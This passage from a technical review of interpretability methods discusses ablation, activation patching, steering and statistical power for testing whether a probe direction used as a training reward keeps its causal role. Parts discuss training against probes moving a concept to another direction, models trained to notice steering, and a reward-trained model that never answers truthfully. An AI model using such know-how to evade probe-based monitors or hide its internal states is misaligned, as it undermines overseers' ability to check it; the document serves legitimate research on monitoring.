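| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, removing the part of the direction that the output matrix ignores eliminated most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, every direction can affect at least one later layer, so Makelov and colleagues defined the "disconnected" part relative to three attention heads known to matter for the task. Removing that part barely changed the effect. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, because everything the model adds at a token has to pass through it.

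A direction taken from the residual stream is therefore less prone to this problem, but it can still have it. Suppose training makes the later layers ignore the part of u that carries truth but still respond to another part that doesn't vary with truth. The readout would stay accurate and patching along u would still change the answers, so the direction would appear to have kept its causal role.

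### The reply, and what remains of the dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed distributed alignment search, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They argue that a model's activations will naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction can have a disconnected part too. As evidence, they apply the test to the toy network's third coordinate, which Makelov and colleagues treat as the faithful direction. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and they calculate that patching along this vector keeps only 20 percent of the effect.

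That figure depends on leaving the shortened vector at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length one, as the original code does, removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the loss larger. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the rescaled vector gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2·1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full effect. The suspicious direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because the toy network has a single output and only one line of directions affects it. The test therefore can't distinguish the two directions in this network, with or without rescaling. The test works better in GPT-2's MLP layer, where the output has 768 dimensions.

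Wu and colleagues have stronger objections to the language-model evidence. The MLP direction changed the model's preferred name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that shifting the preference by nearly half is a lot for one component, since several components usually contribute to an answer. In a second experiment, on recalling facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

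Both sides accept that a patch can work through a combination of directions like this, but they disagree about whether this is a misleading artifact or a real property of the network. (Geiger co-authored both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.) In practice, a test of a rewarded direction needs to determine whether the network produces the effect when it processes a real input, and replacing the whole activation helps with this.

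Tanyel and Ayvaz made this comparison in 14 language models. They started with the last activation before the output, where replacing the whole activation has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. Replacing only the value along a single direction, learned with the usual loss, had a larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect was 1.6 to 3 times as large, depending on the model. When they changed the loss to target the effect of replacing the entire input, the effects of the learned directions differed from that target by a median of 3 percent. The excess therefore came mostly from the search for a direction, because the usual loss favors ever larger effects.

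Patching along one direction can have a larger effect than replacing the whole activation if the rest of the activation changes the output in the opposite way. For example, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1), replacing the whole activation has an effect of 1. Patching along the direction that bisects the angle between Δ and w has an effect of 1.21, and the perpendicular direction contributes −0.21.

In six smaller models, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that replacing the value along a learned direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 of the locations, replacing the direction's value changed the output, but replacing the whole activation had no significant positive effect, even when they also replaced the activation at a second position. Most of these effects were small. When they instead used a difference of means, which is computed without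 searching for a large effect, the effect was close to that of replacing the whole activation on most tasks.

A researcher who patches along u should therefore also patch the whole activation at the same place, in both the original and the trained model. If patching the whole activation has no effect but patching along u does, the result is weak evidence that the model normally uses u. A larger effect from u than from the whole activation doesn't by itself show that u is the wrong direction. In GPT-2, patching along the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful had a larger effect than patching the whole activation.

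### Swapping values between checkpoints

Patching between inputs can show that u has less effect after training, but not whether the model now writes truth more weakly along u or the later layers respond to it less. Exchanging values between the two models can separate these. The researcher runs the same text through the original and trained models, so that the tokens line up, and replaces one model's value along u with the other's:

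h′_new = h_new + (u·h_old − u·h_new)u.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024) introduced a related method, cross-model activation patching, to compare a base model with three fine-tuned versions on entity tracking (following who or what has which property through a text). The components that did the task in the base model still did it in the same way in the fine-tuned models, along with some additional components. The study covered one task and did not examine a rewarded direction.

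For a rewarded direction, the formula (w·u)(u·Δ) shows what to measure. Suppose that before training the readouts of a true and a false statement differ by 2, and that B rises by 2 for each unit along u. Switching from the false value to the true one then raises B by 4. After training, the same switch raises B by only 1. Either the gap between the readouts or the response of the later layers could have shrunk from 2 to 0.5. The table gives the effect in each case:

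| Model supplying the true and false values | Model processing the text | Effect if the gap shrank | Effect if the response shrank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 4 | 4 |
| Trained | Original | 1 | 4 |
| Original | Trained | 4 | 1 |
| Trained | Trained | 1 | 1 |

To fill in a row, the researcher runs the false statement twice in the model processing the text, setting the value along u first to the supplying model's readout for the true statement and then to its readout for the false one. The effect is the difference in B between the two runs. Taking the difference also largely cancels any shift that training added to every readout, as in the fixed-probe runs of *Alignment via Training Against Probes*.

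The result would test the earlier inference about which weights each training method can change. Backpropagating a loss through the probe should by itself change only the gap, while a policy gradient could change either the gap or the response.

If the direction has moved, both will seem to have shrunk. In the earlier example, where the model moved truth to a direction r whose cosine with u is 0.45, both mixed rows would show 45 percent of the original effect. Equal losses in the two mixed rows are therefore a reason to refit the direction. The researcher can then read the original model's value along u and insert it along r in the trained model:

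h′_new = h_new + (u·h_old − r·h_new)r.

If this restores the full effect, the later layers still respond to truth as strongly as before, but along r.

Exchanging the whole activation at every token gives a reference for comparison, a hybrid of the original model's layers up to the probe and the trained model's layers after it. If the hybrid answers like the original model, the change in behavior came mainly from the earlier layers, and if it answers like the trained model, the change came mainly from the later ones. Exchanging either the whole activation or only the direction's value can create activations that neither model produces alone, so an exchange along random directions and a comparison with the control run are still necessary.

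## Pushing along the direction

Patching inserts a value that the model computed for another input. Steering adds an amount that the researcher chooses:

h′ = h + αu,

where α sets the size and sign of the push. Because u has length one, the readout rises by exactly α. In the Lisbon example, a push of α = 3 does the same as the patch did. But steering needs no source input, and it adds 3 to every readout, including those that were already 5. Researchers often apply it at every token while the model writes, which lets them test open-ended behavior as well as single answers.

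### Setting the size of the push

The effect of a given α depends on how large the activations are. Transformers rescale the residual stream to a standard size before each block processes it, so a small push has about half as much effect on an activation of length 100 as on one of length 50. If training doubled the length of the activations, u would seem to have lost influence at a fixed α even if it still made up the same share of each activation.

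Papers scale α differently. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, multiplies a steering factor by the largest activation of the concept in its evaluation data. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) uses the difference between two mean activations at its original length, so α = 1 pushes by the full gap between the means. This is a natural unit for a rewarded direction too, because a push of one gap moves the readout about as far as an average patch from a false statement to a true one.

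The unit also affects what is measured when comparing the models before and after training. For a small push, the change in the yes-or-no score B is about α(w·u), where w is again the gradient of B. Using the same α in both models therefore compares only how strongly the later layers respond to u. Setting α to each model's own gap also includes how strongly the model writes the concept along u. If training halves the gap but doesn't change the response, the retained share is 1 by the first method and 0.5 by the second.

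### The shape of a dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the behavior B against α. If u has the expected influence, B should rise with α in a roughly straight line near zero, and a negative α should lower it. The line can't continue indefinitely. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) analyzes the effect of larger α in a simplified language model where each concept is a set of tokens and the steering vector is a difference of means.

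In their simplified model, a push of strength α changes each token's logit by α times a rate fixed for that token. Token probabilities must sum to 1, so most tokens of the target concept become more likely at first, peak, and then become less likely as probability shifts to the few with the highest rates. The concept's total probability follows an S-shaped curve. For small α, the loss on ordinary text grows in proportion to α². There is no term proportional to α because the simplified model already predicts its training data perfectly, so a push in either direction makes its predictions worse.

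Real transformers also normalize their activations. If α is very large, normalization leaves almost nothing but the pushed direction, and the output stops depending on the prompt.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on 11 language models, using 12 concepts such as joy, evil and lying. The concept curves were mostly S-shaped. In some of the exceptions, punctuation became the most likely next token and the text degenerated. The loss was U-shaped around zero and leveled off at both extremes.

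They suggest finding the largest strength α that doesn't cause obvious degeneration, then choosing the best value below it that keeps the loss within a limit. This makes sense for controlling a model, but it can hide a difference between two models. If the trained model needs twice the strength to reach the same peak effect, comparing the peaks shows no difference. A test that compares a model before and after training should use the same strengths for both and compare the whole curves of effect against strength, especially their slopes near zero.

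### Moving behavior is different from normally driving it

A patch along u changes B by about (w·u)(u·Δ), where u·Δ is the difference along u between the model's own activations on the two inputs. A push replaces u·Δ with α, which the researcher chooses, so it changes B by about α(w·u). A push can therefore have a large effect even along a direction where u·Δ is close to zero, which Makelov and colleagues call dormant.

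A direction like this is easy to build. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) takes its refusal direction from the model's output matrix, which converts the final activation into a score for each word. Pushing along such a direction near the last layer would make refusal words more likely almost automatically, whatever normally causes the model to refuse. The LessWrong post on safety probes also found directions that steer a behavior but don't reduce it when removed.

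Some architectures avoid the problem by design. In the models of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), each concept's direction is a parameter that the model uses to form its predictions, so steering acts on a direction the model already uses. A direction fitted to an ordinary model's activations is only an estimate, and researchers need ablation or patching to show that the model uses it.

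### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A push can also fail for several reasons. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) separate three of them by calculating how a small push changes the probability of words that express a concept.

Let p_i be the probability that the next token is token i, and let r_i be 1 if that token expresses the concept and 0 if it doesn't. The probability that the next token expresses the concept is then q = Σ r_i p_i. Suppose a small push changes the logit of token i by g_i. From the formula that turns logits into probabilities, each probability changes by

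Δp_i ≈ p_i(g_i − ḡ), where ḡ = Σ p_j g_j.

A token becomes more likely only if its logit rises by more than the average. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives

Δq ≈ Σ p_i r_i g_i − q·ḡ.

This is the covariance of r and g, with each token weighted by its probability. A covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

Δq ≈ σ(g) · σ(r) · corr(r, g).

Capacity, σ(g), is how much the push changes the logits relative to one another, mainly among tokens the model was likely to write. Responsiveness, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), so it depends only on q, the concept's probability before the push. It reaches its maximum of 0.5 when q is 0.5 and approaches zero when the concept is almost impossible or almost certain. Alignment, corr(r, g), ranges from −1 to 1 and measures whether the logits that rise belong to the concept's tokens.

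For example, a model might choose between "yes", "no" and "perhaps", where only "yes" expresses the concept. "No" and "perhaps" split the remaining probability equally.

| Case | P("yes") before | Logit changes (yes, no, perhaps) | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | Change in P("yes") |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors high | 0.50 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.050 |
| Later layers barely respond | 0.50 | 0.02, 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1 | +0.005 |
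| "Yes" is very unlikely | 0.02 | 0.2, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1 | +0.004 |
| Push only trades "perhaps" for "no" | 0.50 | 0, 0.14, −0.14 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Push favors "no" | 0.50 | 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.025 |

When "yes" is very unlikely, capacity falls along with responsiveness because both weight tokens by probability. The two are therefore not fully independent.

### How much the factors matter in real models

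Shafran and Geva tested the decomposition on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. They used 50 concepts, including expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini wrote texts that expressed it and neutral texts. The concept's tokens were those that appeared only in the texts expressing it, and its direction was the difference of means.

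They then took 16,000 passages of web text, pushed along each direction at one of the last eight tokens, and measured the change in the concept's probability at the end of the passage. They compared cases in the top quarter for each factor with cases in the bottom quarter. Low capacity alone reduced the effect by 84 percent, and low responsiveness alone by 95 percent. With low alignment, the push made the concept less likely. When all three were low, the effect was close to zero.

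Some of this follows from the algebra, since a product is small when one of its factors is small. The experiment also gives evidence that a formula derived for tiny pushes still works for larger ones, and that unfavorable combinations occur often enough in ordinary text to matter.

The best direction for a concept also varied with the text. For most of the models, the locally best directions for the same concept in two different passages had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from another passage had at most 40 percent of the local direction's alignment, and less than 10 percent in early layers.

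The effect of a push also depends on its position. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", the estimated effect of a push toward green was 3.2 times as large at the earlier word "green" as at the final token. The final token had more capacity, but the alignment there was 0.14, compared with 0.88 at "green".

These findings led Shafran and Geva to modify the probe. They averaged the model's sensitivity to different directions over many texts, kept the 128 most influential directions, and trained a linear probe that could use only those. They scored steering on both how well the output expressed the concept and how fluent it was. The median improvement over an ordinary probe was 17 percent for Llama, 23 percent for Mistral, 57 percent for Qwen and 118 percent for Gemma. The new probes often steered only about as well as a difference of means, so the gains partly reflect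 how poorly ordinary probes steer. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, which shows that removing most of a probe's ineffective directions does little harm to its accuracy.

### Explaining a weaker effect after training

Steering can become weaker after training even if the direction hasn't lost its causal role. One possible cause is the distortion from measuring in probabilities, described earlier. If training raises the normal probability of "yes" from 0.5 to 0.98, a push that still raises the logit of "yes" by 0.2 adds only 0.004 to the probability instead of 0.05.

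Dividing Δq by q(1 − q) corrects for this. The result is approximately the change in the concept's log-odds, log(q/(1 − q)). For a yes-or-no question, this change is nearly the same as the change in B.

Measuring the effect in log-odds doesn't correct for a change in context. A model trained for honesty might start its answers with a hedge, so the push acts on different text, where the push's alignment may be lower. To rule this out, a researcher can give the original and trained models the same prompt and partial answer, then measure the effect at the same token. If steering is as strong as before on this fixed text but weaker when each model writes freely, the drop is probably due to a change in what the trained model writes.

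Computing the three factors for both models on the same fixed text narrows down the cause further. A fall in responsiveness means the output probabilities have changed. A fall in capacity means the push changes the output less, so the next step is to check whether the activations have grown or the later layers respond less to u. If alignment has fallen, the push still affects the output but no longer favors the concept, and the direction may have moved or changed meaning. Refitting the direction would help distinguish the two.

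### Two attempts to steer toward correct answers

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) fitted probes that predict whether an answer is correct on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, they added the probe's direction at every token at layer 20, with strength α from −5 to 5. On 617 held-out questions, the error rate was 0.61 at −5, 0.56 with no push and 0.52 at +5. The often-quoted effect of 9.1 percentage points is the difference between the two extremes, and the improvement over the unsteered model was about 4 points. A random direction changed the error rate by −0.8 points, and a direction perpendicular to the probe's by −0.3. Across six models, the learned direction's effect ranged from 2.8 to 10.0 points.

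The curve has the expected shape, with opposite effects for opposite signs. Cho and colleagues conclude that the direction "participates in producing the output", which is a stronger claim than a steering result supports. They also erased the direction and describe it as necessary, but they measured whether a probe could still detect correctness, not whether the model's answers changed.

A plain random direction is a weak control here, as it is for ablation. Shafran and Geva found that difference-of-means directions had 90 percent more capacity than random ones, and probe directions had 38 percent more. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stronger control. It shuffles the labels in the training data and takes the difference of means between the resulting groups. This should give a direction that activations vary along but that is unrelated to the concept.

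Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, had no such success with Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs the same 48 layers four times for every token. Probes could predict from the first 48 tokens of reasoning whether the final answer to a logic problem would be right, with an AUROC of 0.758. Kirin tried to steer toward success with directions chosen in seven ways:

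- the weights of a probe
- the same weights rescaled to match the activations
- the difference between the means for successful and unsuccessful answers
- the gradient of a probe's score
- three small trained networks that produce a push, each with a different training objective

None of the pushes consistently changed the success rate on held-out questions. The steering code seemed to work, since a push of zero reproduced normal output exactly and larger pushes had larger effects. One of the trained networks raised its reward during training, but on 12 held-out tasks it did no better than a push of the same size in a random direction.

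The evaluations were small, and the directions came from older probes, not the one that scored 0.758. Even so, steering toward correct reasoning may be hard because a signal can predict failure without containing anything that would help the model solve the problem. On one set of logic problems, for example, the early probe mostly identified wrong answers that the model was about to give too soon. A null result for a concept like correct reasoning, before or after training, is therefore weaker evidence about the direction than a null result for a behavior the model can easily produce.

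### Detection and steering rank directions differently

AxBench tested directions for 500 concepts in two Gemma-2 models, using the same direction to detect a concept and to steer the model toward it. A language model gave each steered response separate scores from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

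| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature with the best AUROC in training | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Autoencoder feature labeled with the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |

The linear probe matched the difference of means at detecting concepts but steered less than half as well. Choosing autoencoder features by AUROC greatly improved detection and slightly worsened steering. If a developer's reward came from a linear probe, steering along the probe's direction is therefore likely to be weak even before training, which would make any drop after training hard to measure.

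Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found a sharper contrast in Llama-3.1-8B. They gave the model conflicting instructions, such as a developer asking for JSON and a user asking for plain text. On the four conflicts they used for steering, the unsteered model followed the developer in 13.2 percent of usable responses. Steering along the direction that best separated the two outcomes, Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋), raised this only to 15.6 percent and caused refusals and repetition. One possible reason is the noise-canceling coordinates discussed earlier.

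Averaging four logistic regression probes, one for each conflict, gave a better direction. At layer 12, it raised the rate to 39.5 percent at α = 5 and 53.0 percent at α = 7, after which the rate leveled off. Used separately at α = 5, the four probes reached only 11 to 26 percent. Averaging may have canceled out parts that were specific to one conflict. In two of the eight combinations of conflict and role, the model still almost never followed the developer. The main comparison has no random direction as a control, though the learned directions that failed partly serve as one.

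### Checking the quality of the output

One of the pooled probes in the same experiments seemed to double the rate at which the model followed the developer, to 27.6 percent, but 98.3 percent of the outputs were repetition loops, which the automatic checker still classified. Balp-Straffon and colleagues therefore count only responses that pass a quality filter. Reports should also give the share of responses that pass, because if a push ruins 98 percent of them, the success rate comes from a small and unusual sample.

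A checker can also misjudge fluent text. When the developer asked for the present tense and the user for the past, one steered response used the future tense, telling someone seeking budgeting tips that they "will not be able to cook meals from scratch". The checker counted this as a success because it found no past-tense verbs.

Yang and colleagues measured side effects more broadly, testing 23 methods on 15 metrics that include knowledge, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks. Side effects generally grew with the intended effect. Any steering method that had a stronger intended effect than a well-written prompt also did more damage overall. Weak pushes sometimes improved unrelated abilities, and reversing the direction removed or reversed the gain. Side effects like these depend on the direction, so a random-direction control won't reveal them.

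Quality can also change with the prompts. In the smaller of the two Gemma models, steering with a difference of means raised the concept score by 0.31 both on English prompts and on prompts in four other languages. Fluency fell by 0.26 on the English prompts and by 0.58 on the others, on the 2-point scale. A quality check on one kind of prompt may therefore miss damage on another, and a push that is safe for the original model may damage the trained model's output.

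### Models that notice steering

Models can be trained to detect changes to their activations, though steering tests usually assume they can't. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven open models to report whether a concept had been injected into their activations and, if so, which one. On 121 concepts that were not in the training data, the best model detected 95.5 percent of injections and identified the right concept 71.2 percent of the time, with no false alarms on normal runs. Before this training, none of the models detected more than 8.1 percent of injections.

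Detection depended on the direction of the injected vector. One model correctly ignored random vectors of the same length 94 percent of the time, and it rarely detected vectors that pointed away from the kind it had trained on. But detection doesn't seem to depend on a single direction. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) injected the difference between two concepts and then its opposite. If detection depended on one direction, at most one of the two could trigger it, but both did for 23.3 percent of pairs of concepts the model could usually detect.

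A model that notices steering could behave differently during a test. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned five models to notice steering, then steered both the original and fine-tuned versions toward wrong answers on factual questions. Noticing didn't help the models resist, and the fine-tuned versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. Fonseca Rivera and Africa attribute this partly to fluency. At the highest steering strength, 55 percent of one original model's responses were incoherent, while its fine-tuned version kept writing clearly and gave the wrong answer. The fine-tuning also damaged some models' general abilities, which may have made them easier to steer.

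The same thing could distort a test of a rewarded direction. If training makes a model better at producing coherent text under a large push, steering will appear more effective afterward, even if the direction's role in normal use hasn't changed. Smaller pushes, at which the model stays coherent both before and after training, reduce this risk.

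## How large a loss the tests can detect

Ablation, patching and steering each give an effect size for the original model and another for the trained one. The retained share compares the two:

R = (effect after training) / (effect before training).

A share of 1 means that the direction influences the behavior as much as it did before training, and a share of 0 means that it no longer has any influence. For example, ablating u might lower the rate of a behavior from 60 percent to 30 percent before training, and from 60 percent to 45 percent afterwards. The effects are 30 and 15 points, so the share R is 0.5. But with too few prompts, we could easily measure a share of 0.5 even if the direction's influence had not changed.

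### How many prompts a test needs

Suppose a researcher draws 100 separate prompts for each of the four conditions (the original and trained models, each with and without ablation). A rate p measured on n prompts has a variance of p(1 − p)/n, and the four variances add up:

(0.6 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 100 = 0.9375 / 100 ≈ 0.0094.

The square root is 0.097, so the difference between the two effects has a standard error of about 9.7 points. The true difference of 15 points is 1.55 standard errors, but a conventional test at the 5 percent level requires an estimated difference of at least 1.96. The estimate would reach that threshold in about 34 percent of experiments. In the rest, the researcher would miss that the direction's influence had halved.

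For an 80 percent chance of detection, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. This takes

n = 2.8² × 0.9375 / 0.15² ≈ 327 prompts per condition.

The same multiple gives the smallest loss that an experiment can reliably detect. With 100 prompts per condition, that loss is 27 points, so an ablation effect of 30 points would have to fall to about 3 before the experiment could reliably detect the loss. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest loss it could reliably detect alongside its null results.

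The retained share is even less certain than the difference. In this example, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 1.19, computed with Fieller's method, a standard choice for ratios. If the effect before training is close to zero, the ratio can take almost any value. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero, and the same rule makes sense for retained shares.

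Using the same prompts in all four conditions greatly reduces the standard error, because differences between prompts cancel. Suppose the same 60 percent of prompts produce the behavior in both models without ablation. Ablation stops it on half of these prompts before training and on a quarter of these prompts after training. If the prompts affected after training are unrelated to those affected before, the standard error with 100 prompts falls to 5.3 points, and 97 prompts are enough for 80 percent power. If every prompt affected after training was also affected before, the standard error is 3.6 points and 45 prompts are enough.

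Sampling several answers to each prompt helps much less. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.8, five answers to each of 100 prompts carry about as much information as 119 independent answers. Nadaf therefore treats the prompt as the unit of analysis. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise computes its confidence intervals by resampling whole questions, each with its five conversations.

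Testing more prompts also can't show whether a second training run would give the same result. The sample for a claim about a training method should be a set of runs with different random seeds, and *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (2026) sets up its tests this way.

### Testing many layers and strengths

A researcher who tests 10 layers at 4 strengths runs 40 tests. If training changed nothing, an average of two tests would still show a change significant at the 5 percent level. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 87 percent. Results at neighboring layers are usually correlated, which lowers this chance but doesn't remove the problem.

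The simplest correction divides the 5 percent false-positive rate among the 40 tests. Each test then needs a difference of 3.23 standard errors to count as significant, and 80 percent power takes about 690 separate prompts per condition instead of 327. A researcher who chooses one layer and strength in advance for the main comparison doesn't need the extra prompts, and can still explore the other layers and strengths.

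Checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look convincing also produces more false alarms. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) uses confidence sequences, intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. In one test on GPT-2 Small, a sequence that adapts to the variance of the data needed only 102 runs to establish that patching 13 attention heads restored at least 90 percent of a behavior, while a simpler sequence needed 1,875.

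### When a null result counts as a lost role

Suppose that after training, ablation lowers the behavior only from 60 to 57 percent, again with 100 separate prompts per condition. The drop is not significant, but its 90 percent confidence interval runs from −8.5 to 14.5 points. The direction could therefore have kept nearly half of its original 30-point effect.

A researcher needs an equivalence test to claim that the role is gone. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, the researcher must first choose a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, before seeing the data. The test succeeds if the whole 90 percent confidence interval lies within that margin of zero. The interval is 90 percent because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at the 5 percent level.

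With a margin of 3 points, a tenth of the original effect, the test needs about 4,570 separate prompts per condition for an 80 percent chance of success, even if the true effect is zero. If both conditions use the same prompts and ablation changes 4 percent of answers, half in each direction, about 380 prompts are enough.

A researcher who set no margin in advance can still report the tightest bound the data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. In the example, that bound is 14.5 points. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* cautions that such a bound rules out larger effects but doesn't establish equivalence, because that requires a margin set in advance.

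### What can hide a role that remains

A tight bound is uninformative if the behavior is saturated. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) steered a reward-trained model in a type of context where it never answered truthfully. The model still gave no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at each steering strength, which limits the effect to 0.3 percentage points. The paper notes that the test could detect only an increase, since the rate was already zero. If the probability of a truthful answer was one in a million, steering that multiplied the odds by 100 would probably still produce none in 1,000 trials. This is an extreme case of the nonlinear response in the two-direction model, and measuring log-odds would reveal the effect.

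A push with the wrong sign can also give a null result. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), a feature's direction pointed the opposite way from what the steering code assumed, so the push moved the output into a region that the network sets to zero, and the measured effect was exactly zero.

#### Redundancy and self-repair

Ablation can miss a direction's influence when the model has other copies of the concept. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of chatbot personas, therefore uses steering instead.

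Other parts of the network may also make up for what ablation removes. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model caused another layer to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and could teach the network to tolerate damage. The paper calls this self-repair, and other researchers have found it in individual attention heads and neurons.

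Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that a model can appear to repair itself after an ablation without anything switching on. They studied true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the answer. They set these neurons to a range of values, from the normal value for a statement to the normal value for its opposite, and measured how 81 later directions responded. Of these, 68 responded roughly in proportion, and 52 of the 68 opposed the neurons' signal. Ahmad and colleagues call these 52 directions counterweights. The counterweights already oppose the signal in normal runs, so removing the signal also removes their opposition, which looks like repair.

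Their evidence comes from one task at one token, plus seven attention heads in GPT-2 Small that follow the same rule. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) argues that ablation changes which components matter. It removes the main components first and then looks for others that have become important.

The retained share can be the same under both explanations, even though u's influence on normal answers differs. Suppose u adds 4 to the yes-or-no score B before training and a counterweight subtracts 1, so ablating u lowers B by 3. If training strengthens the counterweight until it subtracts 3, ablating u lowers B by only 1. The retained share is 0.33, which correctly reflects the fall in u's net influence on normal answers. If training instead creates a backup that restores 2 only when u is missing, the retained share is also 0.33, but u matters as much as before in normal runs.

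Removing the value along u in steps can help distinguish a counterweight from a backup that switches on at some threshold. With a counterweight, the effect should grow steadily with the amount removed. With a backup, the first steps should have their full effect and later steps much less.

A second reason not to zero a readout when comparing two models is that doing so can give them different doses on the scale used by Ahmad and colleagues. On that scale, a dose of 1 leaves a value unchanged, 0 moves it to the midpoint between a true statement's value and its false counterpart's, and −1 gives it the counterpart's value. If the readouts are 9 for the true statement and 7 for the false one, setting the true statement's readout to zero is a dose of −8. If training narrows the readouts to 8.5 and 7.5, the same operation is a dose of −16. Moving each value to the midpoint gives both models a dose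 of 0.

#### Signals that fade or travel by another route

Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *Stories in Space*, found that the effect of steering can disappear before it reaches the output. They had Llama-3.1-8B read short stories and rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was after each sentence. Linear probes on the middle layers predicted these ratings well. Adding the happiness probe's direction at one layer raised the happiness readout there, but the increase vanished within a few layers and the ratings didn't change. When they steered a span of seven layers, the effect lasted to the output.

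Bigelow and colleagues attribute the fading to self-repair, but the model doesn't cancel every push toward happiness, because steering along a difference of means worked at a single layer. The probe's direction may instead have contained components that later layers don't carry forward. Steering seven layers also adds more in total than steering one, so a larger push at a single layer would have been a useful comparison.

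A test at a single token can miss a signal that travels through other tokens. According to *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026), removing the refusal direction at one token suppressed refusal only weakly, whereas Arditi and colleagues had suppressed it by removing the direction at every layer and token. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (2026) ablates layers one at a time to locate the effect, then ablates layers 8 to 15 together. If joint ablation works and individual ablation doesn't, several layers probably carry the signal.

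There is still a good case for using a single-layer test as the main comparison. *Lagged Coupling* (2026) steers along a fixed direction at one layer so that every checkpoint gets the same intervention. A more elaborate method could fit some checkpoints better than others. The paper treats a null result as evidence that a direction that is good for reading may be poor for steering, not that steering is impossible. It therefore makes sense to try several layers after a null result at one.

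### What can imitate a role that has gone

Steering by a large amount may work through parts of the network that normal activations never engage. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* found that steering along published features that control whether a model declines to answer for lack of knowledge had strong effects, but patching in values from real inputs transferred little of the behavior. After training, steering along a direction could similarly still change behavior even if the direction had lost its normal role.

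Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily interventions work through such routes. They added hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention produced unusual activations. Liu and Chen then switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them.

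They ran distributed alignment search on the altered models, using a task about choosing "he" or "she". When the hidden pathways produced visibly abnormal activity in individual neurons, 81 to 100 percent of the successes came mostly from those pathways. The distance between an altered activation and its nearest natural neighbors was worse than chance at identifying these false successes, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. So reporting that distance, as Grant and colleagues recommend, is not enough to detect them.

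A better check limits every later neuron to the range it shows in normal runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed neurons outside those ranges. When only the combination of neuron values was abnormal, the AUROC was 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

At most 0.8 percent of successful interventions in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models relied on neurons outside their normal ranges. About 30 percent did in one test on unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, in which Liu and Chen barred the search from the genuine direction. The problem may be rare for ordinary directions and more common when a researcher keeps searching after the obvious direction has failed, which could easily happen after training.

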